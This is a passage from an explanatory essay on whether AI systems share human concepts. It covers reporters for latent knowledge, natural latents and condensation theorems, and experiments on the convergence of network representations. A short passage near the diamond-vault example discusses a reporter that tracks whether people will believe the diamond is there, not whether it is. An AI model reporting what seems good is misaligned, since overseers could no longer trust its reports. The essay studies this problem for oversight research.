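- **Few examples of what matters.** When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only one method scored above 0.75 AUROC at detecting malicious ones. It was a probe trained on simple comparisons of size, which reached 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a smaller one.
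- **Questions with no factual answer.** The researchers mixed solutions to math problems with political opinions. Ideally, a method would give the opinions scores near the middle, but they accounted for more than 40% of the variation in every method's scores.

A reporter with the last of these faults could give a confident answer about whether the chipped cup is a mug. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

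## Natural latents: when two models must share a variable

A reporter trained on human answers can learn the wrong variable because nothing guarantees that the model it reads uses a person's concepts. John Wentworth argues that the structure of the physical world makes shared concepts likely. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) gives the example of a gear, which consists of a vast number of jostling atoms. To predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, you need only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* has three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and the third is that many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same ones.

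If all this is true, designers could find some belief targets in the data instead of choosing them. Wentworth calls the hypothesis "ultimately" an empirical claim. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supports the third part mathematically by proving conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must share a variable. Without such conditions, the models could differ completely inside, as Quine's argument about translation suggests.

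### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two cameras in a room point at different walls. Each image shows whether the lamp is on, because the wall is either lit or dark, and each also contains random specks unrelated to the other camera. Call the images X₁ and X₂, and let Λ be the latent variable "the lamp is on". Then Λ is a *natural latent* over the two images if it meets two conditions.

The first is *mediation*, which means that the parts of the data are independent given Λ:

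$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

For someone who knows that the lamp is on, the first image gives no further help in predicting the second. The second condition is *redundancy*, which means that each part alone determines Λ:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Either camera is enough to tell whether the lamp is on. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion to the paper, describes a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy as "all and only" the information that the parts share. Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything the images share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else.

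Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure, in bits, how far a variable falls short of each. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the parts still share given Λ. The redundancy error for each part is Ent(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains given only that part.

### The guarantee and its direction

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂. The agents' latent variables can be completely different, but each must satisfy mediation, meaning that it fully explains the relationship between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem implies that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses.

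To see why in the lamp example, suppose that the lamp is on with probability q given some value of Bob's latent. Both images reveal whether the lamp is on, so the probability that both show a lit wall is q. But the images are independent given Bob's latent, so this probability must also be q × q. The two are equal only if q is 0 or 1, so every value of Bob's latent determines whether the lamp is on. In general, any latent that makes two parts independent must determine whatever can be read from either one alone.

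The approximate version is easiest to state in information theory, the language in which *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem again:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + \mathrm{Ent}(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + \mathrm{Ent}(\Lambda_A \mid X_2).$$

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. The first image leaves at most the second term on the right unresolved. The second image resolves everything the first does, except for at most the third term. What both images resolve is information they share beyond Bob's latent, which the first term measures.

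The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob could use the whole first image, including its specks, as his latent, because conditioning on it also makes the two images independent. We could then work out the lamp's state from Bob's latent, but not the specks from the lamp's state. If Bob's latent is also natural, it and the lamp's state are functions of each other, so they carry the same information under different labels.

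The second theorem shows that no weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee that it is a function of Bob's. Bob can use all of X₁ as his latent, or all of X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be redundant, meaning that each part alone determines it.

A trained network can take Bob's place. Suppose its activations after the first image contain everything in that image that helps predict the second. The two images are then independent given those activations, so the state of the lamp must be a function of the activations.

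### Gas, coins and sensors

In a gas that has settled to a uniform temperature, the parts are small, widely separated chunks, each containing a huge number of molecules. Any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy nearly holds. Collisions scramble everything else, so given the temperature, the molecules' positions and speeds in one chunk give almost no information about those in another. Bob might track every molecule or use quantities no physicist has named, but as long as his latent explains why the chunks resemble one another, it approximately determines the temperature.

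Wentworth and Lorell work out the errors for a coin. Its bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The two batches usually have the same majority, and someone who sees only the second has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell use twice the redundancy error to conclude that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The inequality above halves this to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

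The majority is not itself a good natural latent, because it fails mediation. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time nearly always have the same majority, but the number of heads in the first batch would help a great deal in predicting the second. Altogether the batches share about 3.9 bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* treats the bias of a die as a natural latent "to reasonable precision", and the choice of precision involves a trade-off:

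| What Carol records from the first batch | Redundancy error for the second batch | Shared information left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Which side had the majority | 0.058 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Share of heads, in ten equal bands | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 bits | 0 |

Finer bands explain more of what the batches share, but they make the second batch less likely to fall in the same band as the first, and no row has two small errors. A schema designer faces the same trade-off when deciding how many levels of "clean" to label, and the theorems don't determine the right number.

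In the third example, two sensors each read 0 or 1 equally often, and they agree 90% of the time. There is no exact natural latent here. Redundancy would require a function of the first reading that always equals some function of the second. All four combinations of readings occur, so only a constant qualifies, and a constant doesn't explain why the sensors usually agree. The approximate candidates compare as follows, in bits:

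| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, first sensor | Redundancy error, second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| The first sensor's reading | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| "Both sensors read 1" | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| A hidden fact that each sensor gets wrong 5.3% of the time | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The sensors share only 0.53 bits, so an error of 0.47 bits is nearly as large as the information the latent is supposed to capture. If Alice uses the first sensor's reading as her latent and Bob uses the second's, both latents explain the data perfectly but differ one time in ten. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* proves that for any latent computed from two parts, neither redundancy error can exceed the uncertainty about one part given the other. Here that limit is 0.47 bits, which is too loose to guarantee that the two agents' latents agree.

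In the last row, a simulator would log the hidden fact and a designer would probably supervise it, but it isn't close to a natural latent over two such sensors. It would be closer with three sensors in each part instead of one, because a majority vote within either part would then be wrong less than 1% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping because their error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. For example, they would treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500.

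### From theorem to belief targets

A designer could use the two conditions to test candidates for a schema:

1. Choose two large parts of the data that any good model would have to predict, such as the robot's video from two visits to the kitchen an hour apart.
2. For each candidate variable, train one model to read it from the first part alone and another to read it from the second part alone. Their log losses estimate the redundancy errors, though a weak model makes the error look larger than it is.
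3. Drop or coarsen any variable that either part fails to reveal.
4. Predict the second part from the remaining list, and then from the list together with the first part. The improvement estimates the mediation error.
5. If the improvement is large, look for something else that both parts reveal, and repeat.

The mug's location passes step 3 if the robot opens the right cupboard on both visits and nobody moves the mug in between. It can't pass step 4 on its own, because the first visit also shows where the kettle is. The designer therefore tests each variable for redundancy and the whole list for mediation. The first theorem applies to any target that satisfies redundancy, provided that the agent's own latent satisfies mediation. If the list also satisfies mediation, it is complete for these two parts, because anything else that both visits reveal is a function of the list.

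The interval between visits affects which variables pass. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets scrambled. That component is then a natural latent between the start and the end. Over an hour, the mug's location is part of what stays the same. Over a year it probably isn't, but the mug's owner may be, if household members' behavior reveals the owner in both years.

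The designer can also search for variables without labels by training two networks, one on each part, to produce matching outputs. Constant outputs always match, so the search also needs the mediation test to rule out such useless answers. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* instead proposes building a candidate from the data's probability distribution. Resampling redraws one part at random given the others, so the redrawn part keeps only information that the others also contained.

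### Assumptions that a real agent may not meet

Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of the chosen parts. Real agents predict imperfectly, and an agent can lose a variable that matters to people without predicting much worse. Suppose the mug's location amounts to 2 bits, both visits reveal it, and a network has forgotten it. The inequality then implies that the network's latent leaves at least 2 bits of shared information unexplained. That is a tiny loss in a video where a single frame may contain thousands of bits, so training may never correct it. Guo and colleagues' networks lost track of objects that had gone out of view, even though the objects could reappear.

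The agents must also agree on how to divide the data into parts, because a different division can make a natural latent disappear. For example, suppose two particles are either both near the left end of a tray or both near the right end, each with its own random jitter that follows a bell curve of the same width. If each part is one particle's position, "left or right" is close to a natural latent. But physicists often describe two particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, and only the midpoint carries information about which end they are at. The midpoint and distance are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant.

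One reply is that physics supplies a preferred division, because influences travel through space from one place to the next. The natural parts would then be separate regions of space or periods of time, and no learning system would receive data that mixed distant regions. This is reasonable for cameras in a kitchen, but it is less convincing as a general rule because midpoints and distances are among the most useful quantities in physics. Someone also still has to choose the regions and their sizes, and the choice matters because a gear's angle is relevant a meter away but not in another galaxy.

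A natural latent may also not exist, as with the sensors. Categories cause a related difficulty, because one example may not be typical. A single dog may have three legs, for instance. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* therefore takes large random groups of dogs as the parts, so that each group reveals the general statistics of dogs. A commenter there points out that "tree" isn't a natural latent when the parts are individual trees, because two firs share more than the properties common to all trees and so aren't independent given those properties. The commenter suggests a hierarchy, in which "fir" and "acacia" explain what individual trees of each kind share, and "tree" explains what firs and acacias share.

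### What the guarantee leaves open

One variable can be a function of another and still be hard to compute from it. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original for anyone with unlimited computing time. Likewise, a network could encode the mug's location in a form that no practical probe could read. The distinction between "mine" and "black" in Othello was a mild case, because multiplying by the player to move recovered the color.

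The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the agent's actions depend on the variable. The agent's latent must contain the variable because it explains the data, but a policy that takes this latent as input might not use the variable, so the tests of behavior described earlier are still necessary.

A natural latent also doesn't have to be anything people care about. In the main example in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, one artist draws random green and purple lines, then gives a copy of only the green ones to a second artist, who adds new purple lines. The green lines are an exact natural latent between the two pictures, even though they are arbitrary. Another commenter raises a problem closer to oversight: if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" probably is too. In the vault example, the variable shared across one set of observations may be whether the diamond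 is there, while the variable shared across another may be whether people will believe it is there. A predictor that models both sets well has to contain both variables, so a designer can't use the theorem to tell which one a reporter has learned.

### Objections to the hypothesis

A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* separates a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, that short summaries work well, from a "unique" one, that only one set of summaries is right. Only the second would ensure that an AI system's concepts match ours. Another commenter gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a reference island, sometimes imaginary, against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and the navigators struggled with Western maps, although both groups knew the same sea.

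Wentworth holds that minds may use different natural abstractions, but not slightly different ones. For example, people who live near the equator may have no concept of snow, but people who have one will either mean the same thing by it or have a clearly finer set of concepts. Wentworth's evidence is that people learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if its possible meanings formed a continuum. The coin is a counterexample to the strongest reading of Wentworth's claim, since the data don't favor ten bands over eleven. The navigators are a weaker objection to the theorem than to the hypothesis, because one who steers by the stars and one who steers by a chart need to predict different observations.

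Finding the general properties of mugs by comparing groups of mugs may also be circular, because it requires knowing which objects are mugs. The reply in the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* is that clustering programs face the same problem and solve it. They calculate each cluster's properties from its members and assign members according to those properties, and usually only a few solutions satisfy both requirements. For the separate problem of choosing which properties to measure, the reply relies on the idea that good clusters stay much the same under many choices.

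A harder objection to answer is that redundancy rules out information that several parts hold only jointly. For example, whether the robot pressed its door button depended on both the door and the battery and could not be inferred from either one alone, so the press is not a natural latent over the two. A commenter gives the example of a dog, since you can't tell from any single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat.

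Wentworth agrees that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. One alternative is to require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. That condition fails as it stands, because information can be encoded so that it can be recovered from any 2% of the parts while any smaller share reveals nothing about it. Such codes require each part to hold a huge amount of information, so Wentworth hopes that limiting the size of the parts would rule them out.

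Some earlier theorems held only in the limit of infinite distance, which critics considered a poor guide to objects such as a gear or a mug. The 2025 theorems address that criticism by giving explicit errors for finite data. They don't show that most physical systems have good natural latents or that human concepts correspond to them, so the first two claims of the hypothesis need experimental evidence.

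### Condensation: several variables at once

A natural latent puts everything the parts share into one variable, but a schema needs separate variables, some about the whole kitchen and others about a single cupboard. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* deals with this case.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible for every combination of questions. Information that bears on two questions should go in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk would fetch it twice if a visitor asked both.

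Kirchner (2026) works through a small example in *Elementary Condensation*. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two options in that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic carries 1 bit of information, and each word's choice within the topic carries 1 more. Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits, although the pair contains only 3. If the topic has its own notebook, tagged with all three words, answering any question requires reading exactly as many bits as the words in question contain. Eisenstat calls this *perfect condensation*.

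If two people each make a perfect condensation of the same data, their condensations must largely agree. For any group of questions, each person's collection of notebooks whose tags include all of those questions determines the other's. *A Summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) proves that every natural latent gives a simple condensation, and that agreement between natural latents is a special case of this agreement theorem for condensations. It also shows how to build a weaker kind of natural latent from any good condensation. This weaker latent can be recovered from all the parts of the data but one, though not necessarily from a single part alone.

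Perfect condensation requires each observation alone to determine every shared variable that contributes to it, which is as demanding as redundancy. Demski notes that some data have no good condensation, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks. Demski also suggests thinking of the given variables as questions that interest us. People would then still choose the questions, and the theory would determine how to organize the answers.

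Kirchner computed condensation scores for features from small language models, and knew of no earlier attempt to compute such scores. In artificial data with seven planted concepts, features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations with a few active features at a time, closed 86% of the gap between the score for storing each item separately and the ideal score. They also scored better than principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis scored better when the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder used a separate yes-or-no feature for each word. Kirchner did not test the prediction that matters for belief targets, which is that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

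In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for looser conditions that still produce agreement, and describes a case where requiring variables to match one to one seems too strict. In a random walk, a position moves up or down by one at each step. One person might summarize the walk by the position halfway through, then by the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another might cut it at different times. Both summaries explain the walk equally well because, given the position at any cut, the steps before it are independent of the steps after it. Eisenstat expects a few of one person's variables to nearly determine each of the other's, though no variable in one summary has to match a single variable in the other.

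## Do learned systems converge on the same variables?

The theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two models must share variables. Whether trained networks share them is an empirical question, and "convergence" can mean different things in the experiments. Two networks have a shared geometry if they place the same inputs close together. They have shared features if individual variables in one have counterparts in the other. They have human concepts if those variables match ones that people use, such as "clean" or "in the cupboard".

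Designers could avoid choosing belief targets only if learned systems converged on human concepts, and evidence of shared geometry doesn't establish that they do. Suppose one network represents each mug by two numbers, x for how clean it is and y for how far away it is. A second network stores (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2 instead. This is a rotation, so the distance between any two mugs' representations is the same in both networks, but neither number in the second network measures how clean a mug is or how far away it is. A designer could find the direction for cleanliness by training a linear probe on labeled examples, but couldn't identify it from the geometry alone.

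### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality.

The main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each paired with its caption. A vision network turned each picture into an embedding, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each pair, the researchers listed the ten closest pictures and the ten closest captions. The score is the average share of pairs that appear in both lists. Random lists would score about 0.01.

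Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbors in ten coincided. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favors simple solutions.

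They also prove convergence in an idealized world. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. In the best solution, the inner product of the embeddings of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

$$K(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If every picture and every sentence identifies exactly one event, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so both networks arrive at the same K. But inner products determine embeddings only up to rotation and reflection, so even this ideal case guarantees shared geometry and not shared features.

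Real observations also lose information. Touch reveals a mug's shape but not its color, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. More detailed captions raised the alignment scores.

Their study of color comes closer to testing human concepts. They estimated distances between colors from how often the colors occur together in photographs, and compared them with distances in language models. Both sets of distances roughly matched those in human color perception.

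### Neighbors, distances and scale

Later researchers reanalyzed the Wikipedia test and reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they compared different properties. Suppose three mugs are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one network, and at 1, 4 and 9 in another. The fourth mug has the same nearest neighbors in both networks, but the distances don't match.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher chance scores on measures that use all the similarities, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best-matching pair is more likely to score well by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions, repeated the whole calculation (including the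 choice of layers), and counted only what exceeded the shuffled scores.

After this correction, the correlation between linear CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart they are.

Even the agreement on neighbors is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between a vision network's ten nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the search grew from 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 15 million. The closest match to a picture of a car in a small collection may be just another car, but in a large collection a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

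When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbors, the overlap stayed stable. They also averaged the pictures in each category into a single point. The similarities between categories then correlated at 0.79 between vision and language models, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Different language models order the items within a category in much the same way, so the disagreement about finer details isn't just noise.

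*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared different types of pairs on collections of 256 to 16,384 images. The table shows its median trends, converted to the change in ten-neighbor overlap each time the collection doubles.

| Pair | Change in overlap per doubling |
|---|---|
| One language model trained from two random seeds | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
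| Chance | −50% |

They argue that at least part of the fall comes from comparing inputs at shorter distances as the collection grows. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' findings, since networks can share broad categories without sharing the finer order.

Agreement may still extend beyond local neighborhoods, but the evidence from minimum spanning trees is limited. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared these trees, which are the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for chance. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the neighbor test.

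They also found that the correction for chance can remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although this family had only three sizes. For the Pythia models, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. But normalizing the embeddings differently reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbor overlap for another family, BLOOMZ. So it remains unclear whether larger networks are converging on the same distances, though the evidence for shared broad categories is much firmer.

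Newer evidence also weakens the prediction that language models will keep aligning more closely with vision as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests did not follow the earlier trend towards closer alignment.

### Translating between text models

The strongest evidence for shared geometry comes from models that all process text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from one model to another without any examples of the same passage in both. They took embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from the other, and trained a translator called vec2vec to meet several requirements:

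- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding translated to the other model and back should return to its starting point.
- Translation should preserve how similar passages are to one another.

This can work only if the two sets of embeddings have similar shapes, much as someone could line up two unlabeled maps of the same coast.

To test the translator, the researchers checked whether each translated embedding was closer to its correct target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. For pairs of text models built on different base networks, this was true 82% to 100% of the time, but almost never true of untranslated embeddings. Embeddings from models built on the same base network matched nearly perfectly without translation, so those pairs provide little evidence of convergence.

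Performance dropped on unfamiliar material. On medical records, translation accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With text embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together, accuracy was at most 35% when translating into CLIP and at most 72% when translating out of it. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

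Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks trained on the same type of data with the same objective. The result is impressive within those limits, but a translator converts whole embeddings, so it can succeed without identifying any individual variable.

### Features that change with the seed

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for individual variables in a network. The full set of features an autoencoder learns is called its dictionary. If networks had one natural list of variables, we might expect two autoencoders trained on the same network to find that list.

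In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared.

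Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Dictionary size also affects which features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as unique, complete and indivisible. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2's activations, then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added features improved the reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others mostly repeated information the smaller dictionaries already contained.

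The larger dictionaries' features could also be divided. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on those features, it split one for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A sparse autoencoder's training objective encourages features that combine variables. Suppose a mug can be clean or dirty and in any of four cupboards. The autoencoder could use six features, two for cleanliness and four for location, with two active at a time. It could instead use eight features, one for each combination, such as "clean and in cupboard 3", with only one active at a time. The penalty on active features favors the eight combinations, although a designer would probably prefer the six separate features.

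Autoencoders agree more on the features that matter most to the network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This figure isn't directly comparable with 42% or 30%, because the networks, dictionary sizes and matching rules differed.

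Most features were either stable, appearing in nearly every autoencoder, or unstable, appearing in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features often mentioned word fragments, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings. The unstable features spanned similar subspaces in different autoencoders, and Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders had learned different axes for the same region, like the two networks with rotated mug variables.

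These experiments all compare descriptions of a single network. They show that sparse autoencoders don't reliably find a canonical list, but the network might still have one that another method could find. Some evidence also suggests that different networks share features. Huh and colleagues cite work that found neurons responding to the same patterns in several vision networks, and note that edge detectors are common in early layers. Edges are much simpler than a variable such as "whose mug it is".

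### What nearly equal predictions imply

In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether models that make nearly the same predictions must have similar internal structures. A *transducer* is a model with hidden states. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every combination of observation and next state. Its *interface* is the set of probabilities it gives for observations under every sequence of actions. Two networks trained on different samples from the same world would probably have slightly different interfaces.

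Transducers can make similar predictions without having similar structures. Cifuentes finds simple interfaces that two transducers can produce even when their structures are so different that no approximate mapping connects them.

The result is positive for *linear* transducers, whose states are vectors (not necessarily of probabilities) and whose updates are linear. Suppose one interface has finite rank, as in the five-position float example, and a second differs from it by a small enough amount ε. Then every smallest linear transducer for the second interface maps approximately onto the smallest one for the first, with an error of at most Γε, where the constant Γ depends on the first interface.

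Cifuentes proves a similar result for *predictive* transducers, in which the current state, action and observation determine the next state, as they do for a belief state. The result requires an additional condition on how distinguishable the belief states are.

The theorems support convergence in real networks only if those networks contain such transducers in nearly their smallest form. Cifuentes assumes that they do. Experiments have found belief states in small transformers, but Cifuentes knows of none that found linear transducers in modern networks. A network with spare capacity may also keep information that the smallest transducer would discard.

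Even the smallest linear transducer is unique only up to a change of coordinates, so the theorem doesn't determine individual variables. It also applies only to models that predict the same observations in response to the same actions, so it doesn't show whether a system with a camera and one with radar would converge.

### A shared world or shared data?

Networks may agree because they have similar designs and learn from data that people made. People choose what to photograph and write about, mostly at sizes and speeds that human senses can follow, and even scientific instruments record what people decided to measure. On this view, networks are converging on the human-scale world as people record it. A system that learned from the motion of molecules might learn different variables. Huh and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that researchers often aim for human-like systems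 and that available hardware favors some designs.

Training choices alone can determine whether networks agree. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress and reconstruct data, on separate samples from the same source. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs met the researchers' standard for matching distances or neighbors at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs reliably met it from 4,096 examples upward. Given enough data, both methods still reliably found the same subspace. In this simple case, the training method determined how the networks stretched the information that the data led them to keep.

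One reply to the shared-data objection is that convergence should increase as systems learn more tasks from more varied data, because fewer representations will work for every task. This is plausible, but adding more human-collected datasets doesn't remove the influence of the people who collected them. A stronger reply, from physics, is that some variables, such as the temperature of a gas, are useful whatever data an observer learned from. But this applies only to observers that make predictions at the relevant scale. The cause of convergence may not matter much for a household robot, since the robot works among human-sized objects with sensors that people designed.

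To separate the explanations, researchers could train one network on color video of many kitchens and another on radar recordings of the same events, using different architectures and no captions. They would have to record events that nobody had selected as interesting. They would then test whether both networks represent the mug's position, and whether the agreement holds as they compare more moments. A variable that only one sensor can detect would serve as a control, because the networks shouldn't agree on it. If the networks agreed closely on position, shared captions and shared architecture couldn't be the reason.

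Existing tests give only a partial answer. Koepke and colleagues compared language models with networks trained on video and on sound. As with pictures, broad agreement stayed stable as the collections grew, while fine agreement fell. Stronger language models aligned slightly better with video but no better with sound. They also cite a study that found weaker alignment for networks trained only on 3D data, unless the comparison used carefully selected subspaces. Both explanations fit these results, because the sensors record different information and people still chose what to record and describe.

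### Position, temperature, intent and ownership

The evidence for convergence is strongest for broad object categories, since systems that learn from pictures and systems that learn from text form similar groupings, even in very large collections. The evidence is less direct for the variables that a household robot might need to track.

Of these variables, object position has the strongest case for convergence among systems that observe the same scene. Two cameras can both show where a mug is, and its position affects what each will record next. But networks trained on prediction lost track of objects that had little effect on later observations. Vision and language systems are also less likely to agree on position, because a caption can mention a mug without saying where it is.

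Temperature has the best theoretical support, at least for a gas, but none of these network comparisons tested it separately. A thermometer and an infrared camera can both measure temperature, so systems that use them have a reason to converge on it. A system with only a color camera has much less reason to, as the experiment with the pan of wax showed.

Intent is harder to assess. People often write about intentions, and guessing what a pedestrian wants can help predict where they will walk. But a system could predict this about as well from speed, direction and posture, so good forecasts don't show that the system's variables match what people mean by intent.

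The evidence for convergence is weakest for ownership. Language models may well share the general concept, but shared human data is a likelier explanation here than for other variables, because ownership is a human convention. Two robots could also understand ownership in exactly the same way and still not know who owns the blue mug in a particular household.
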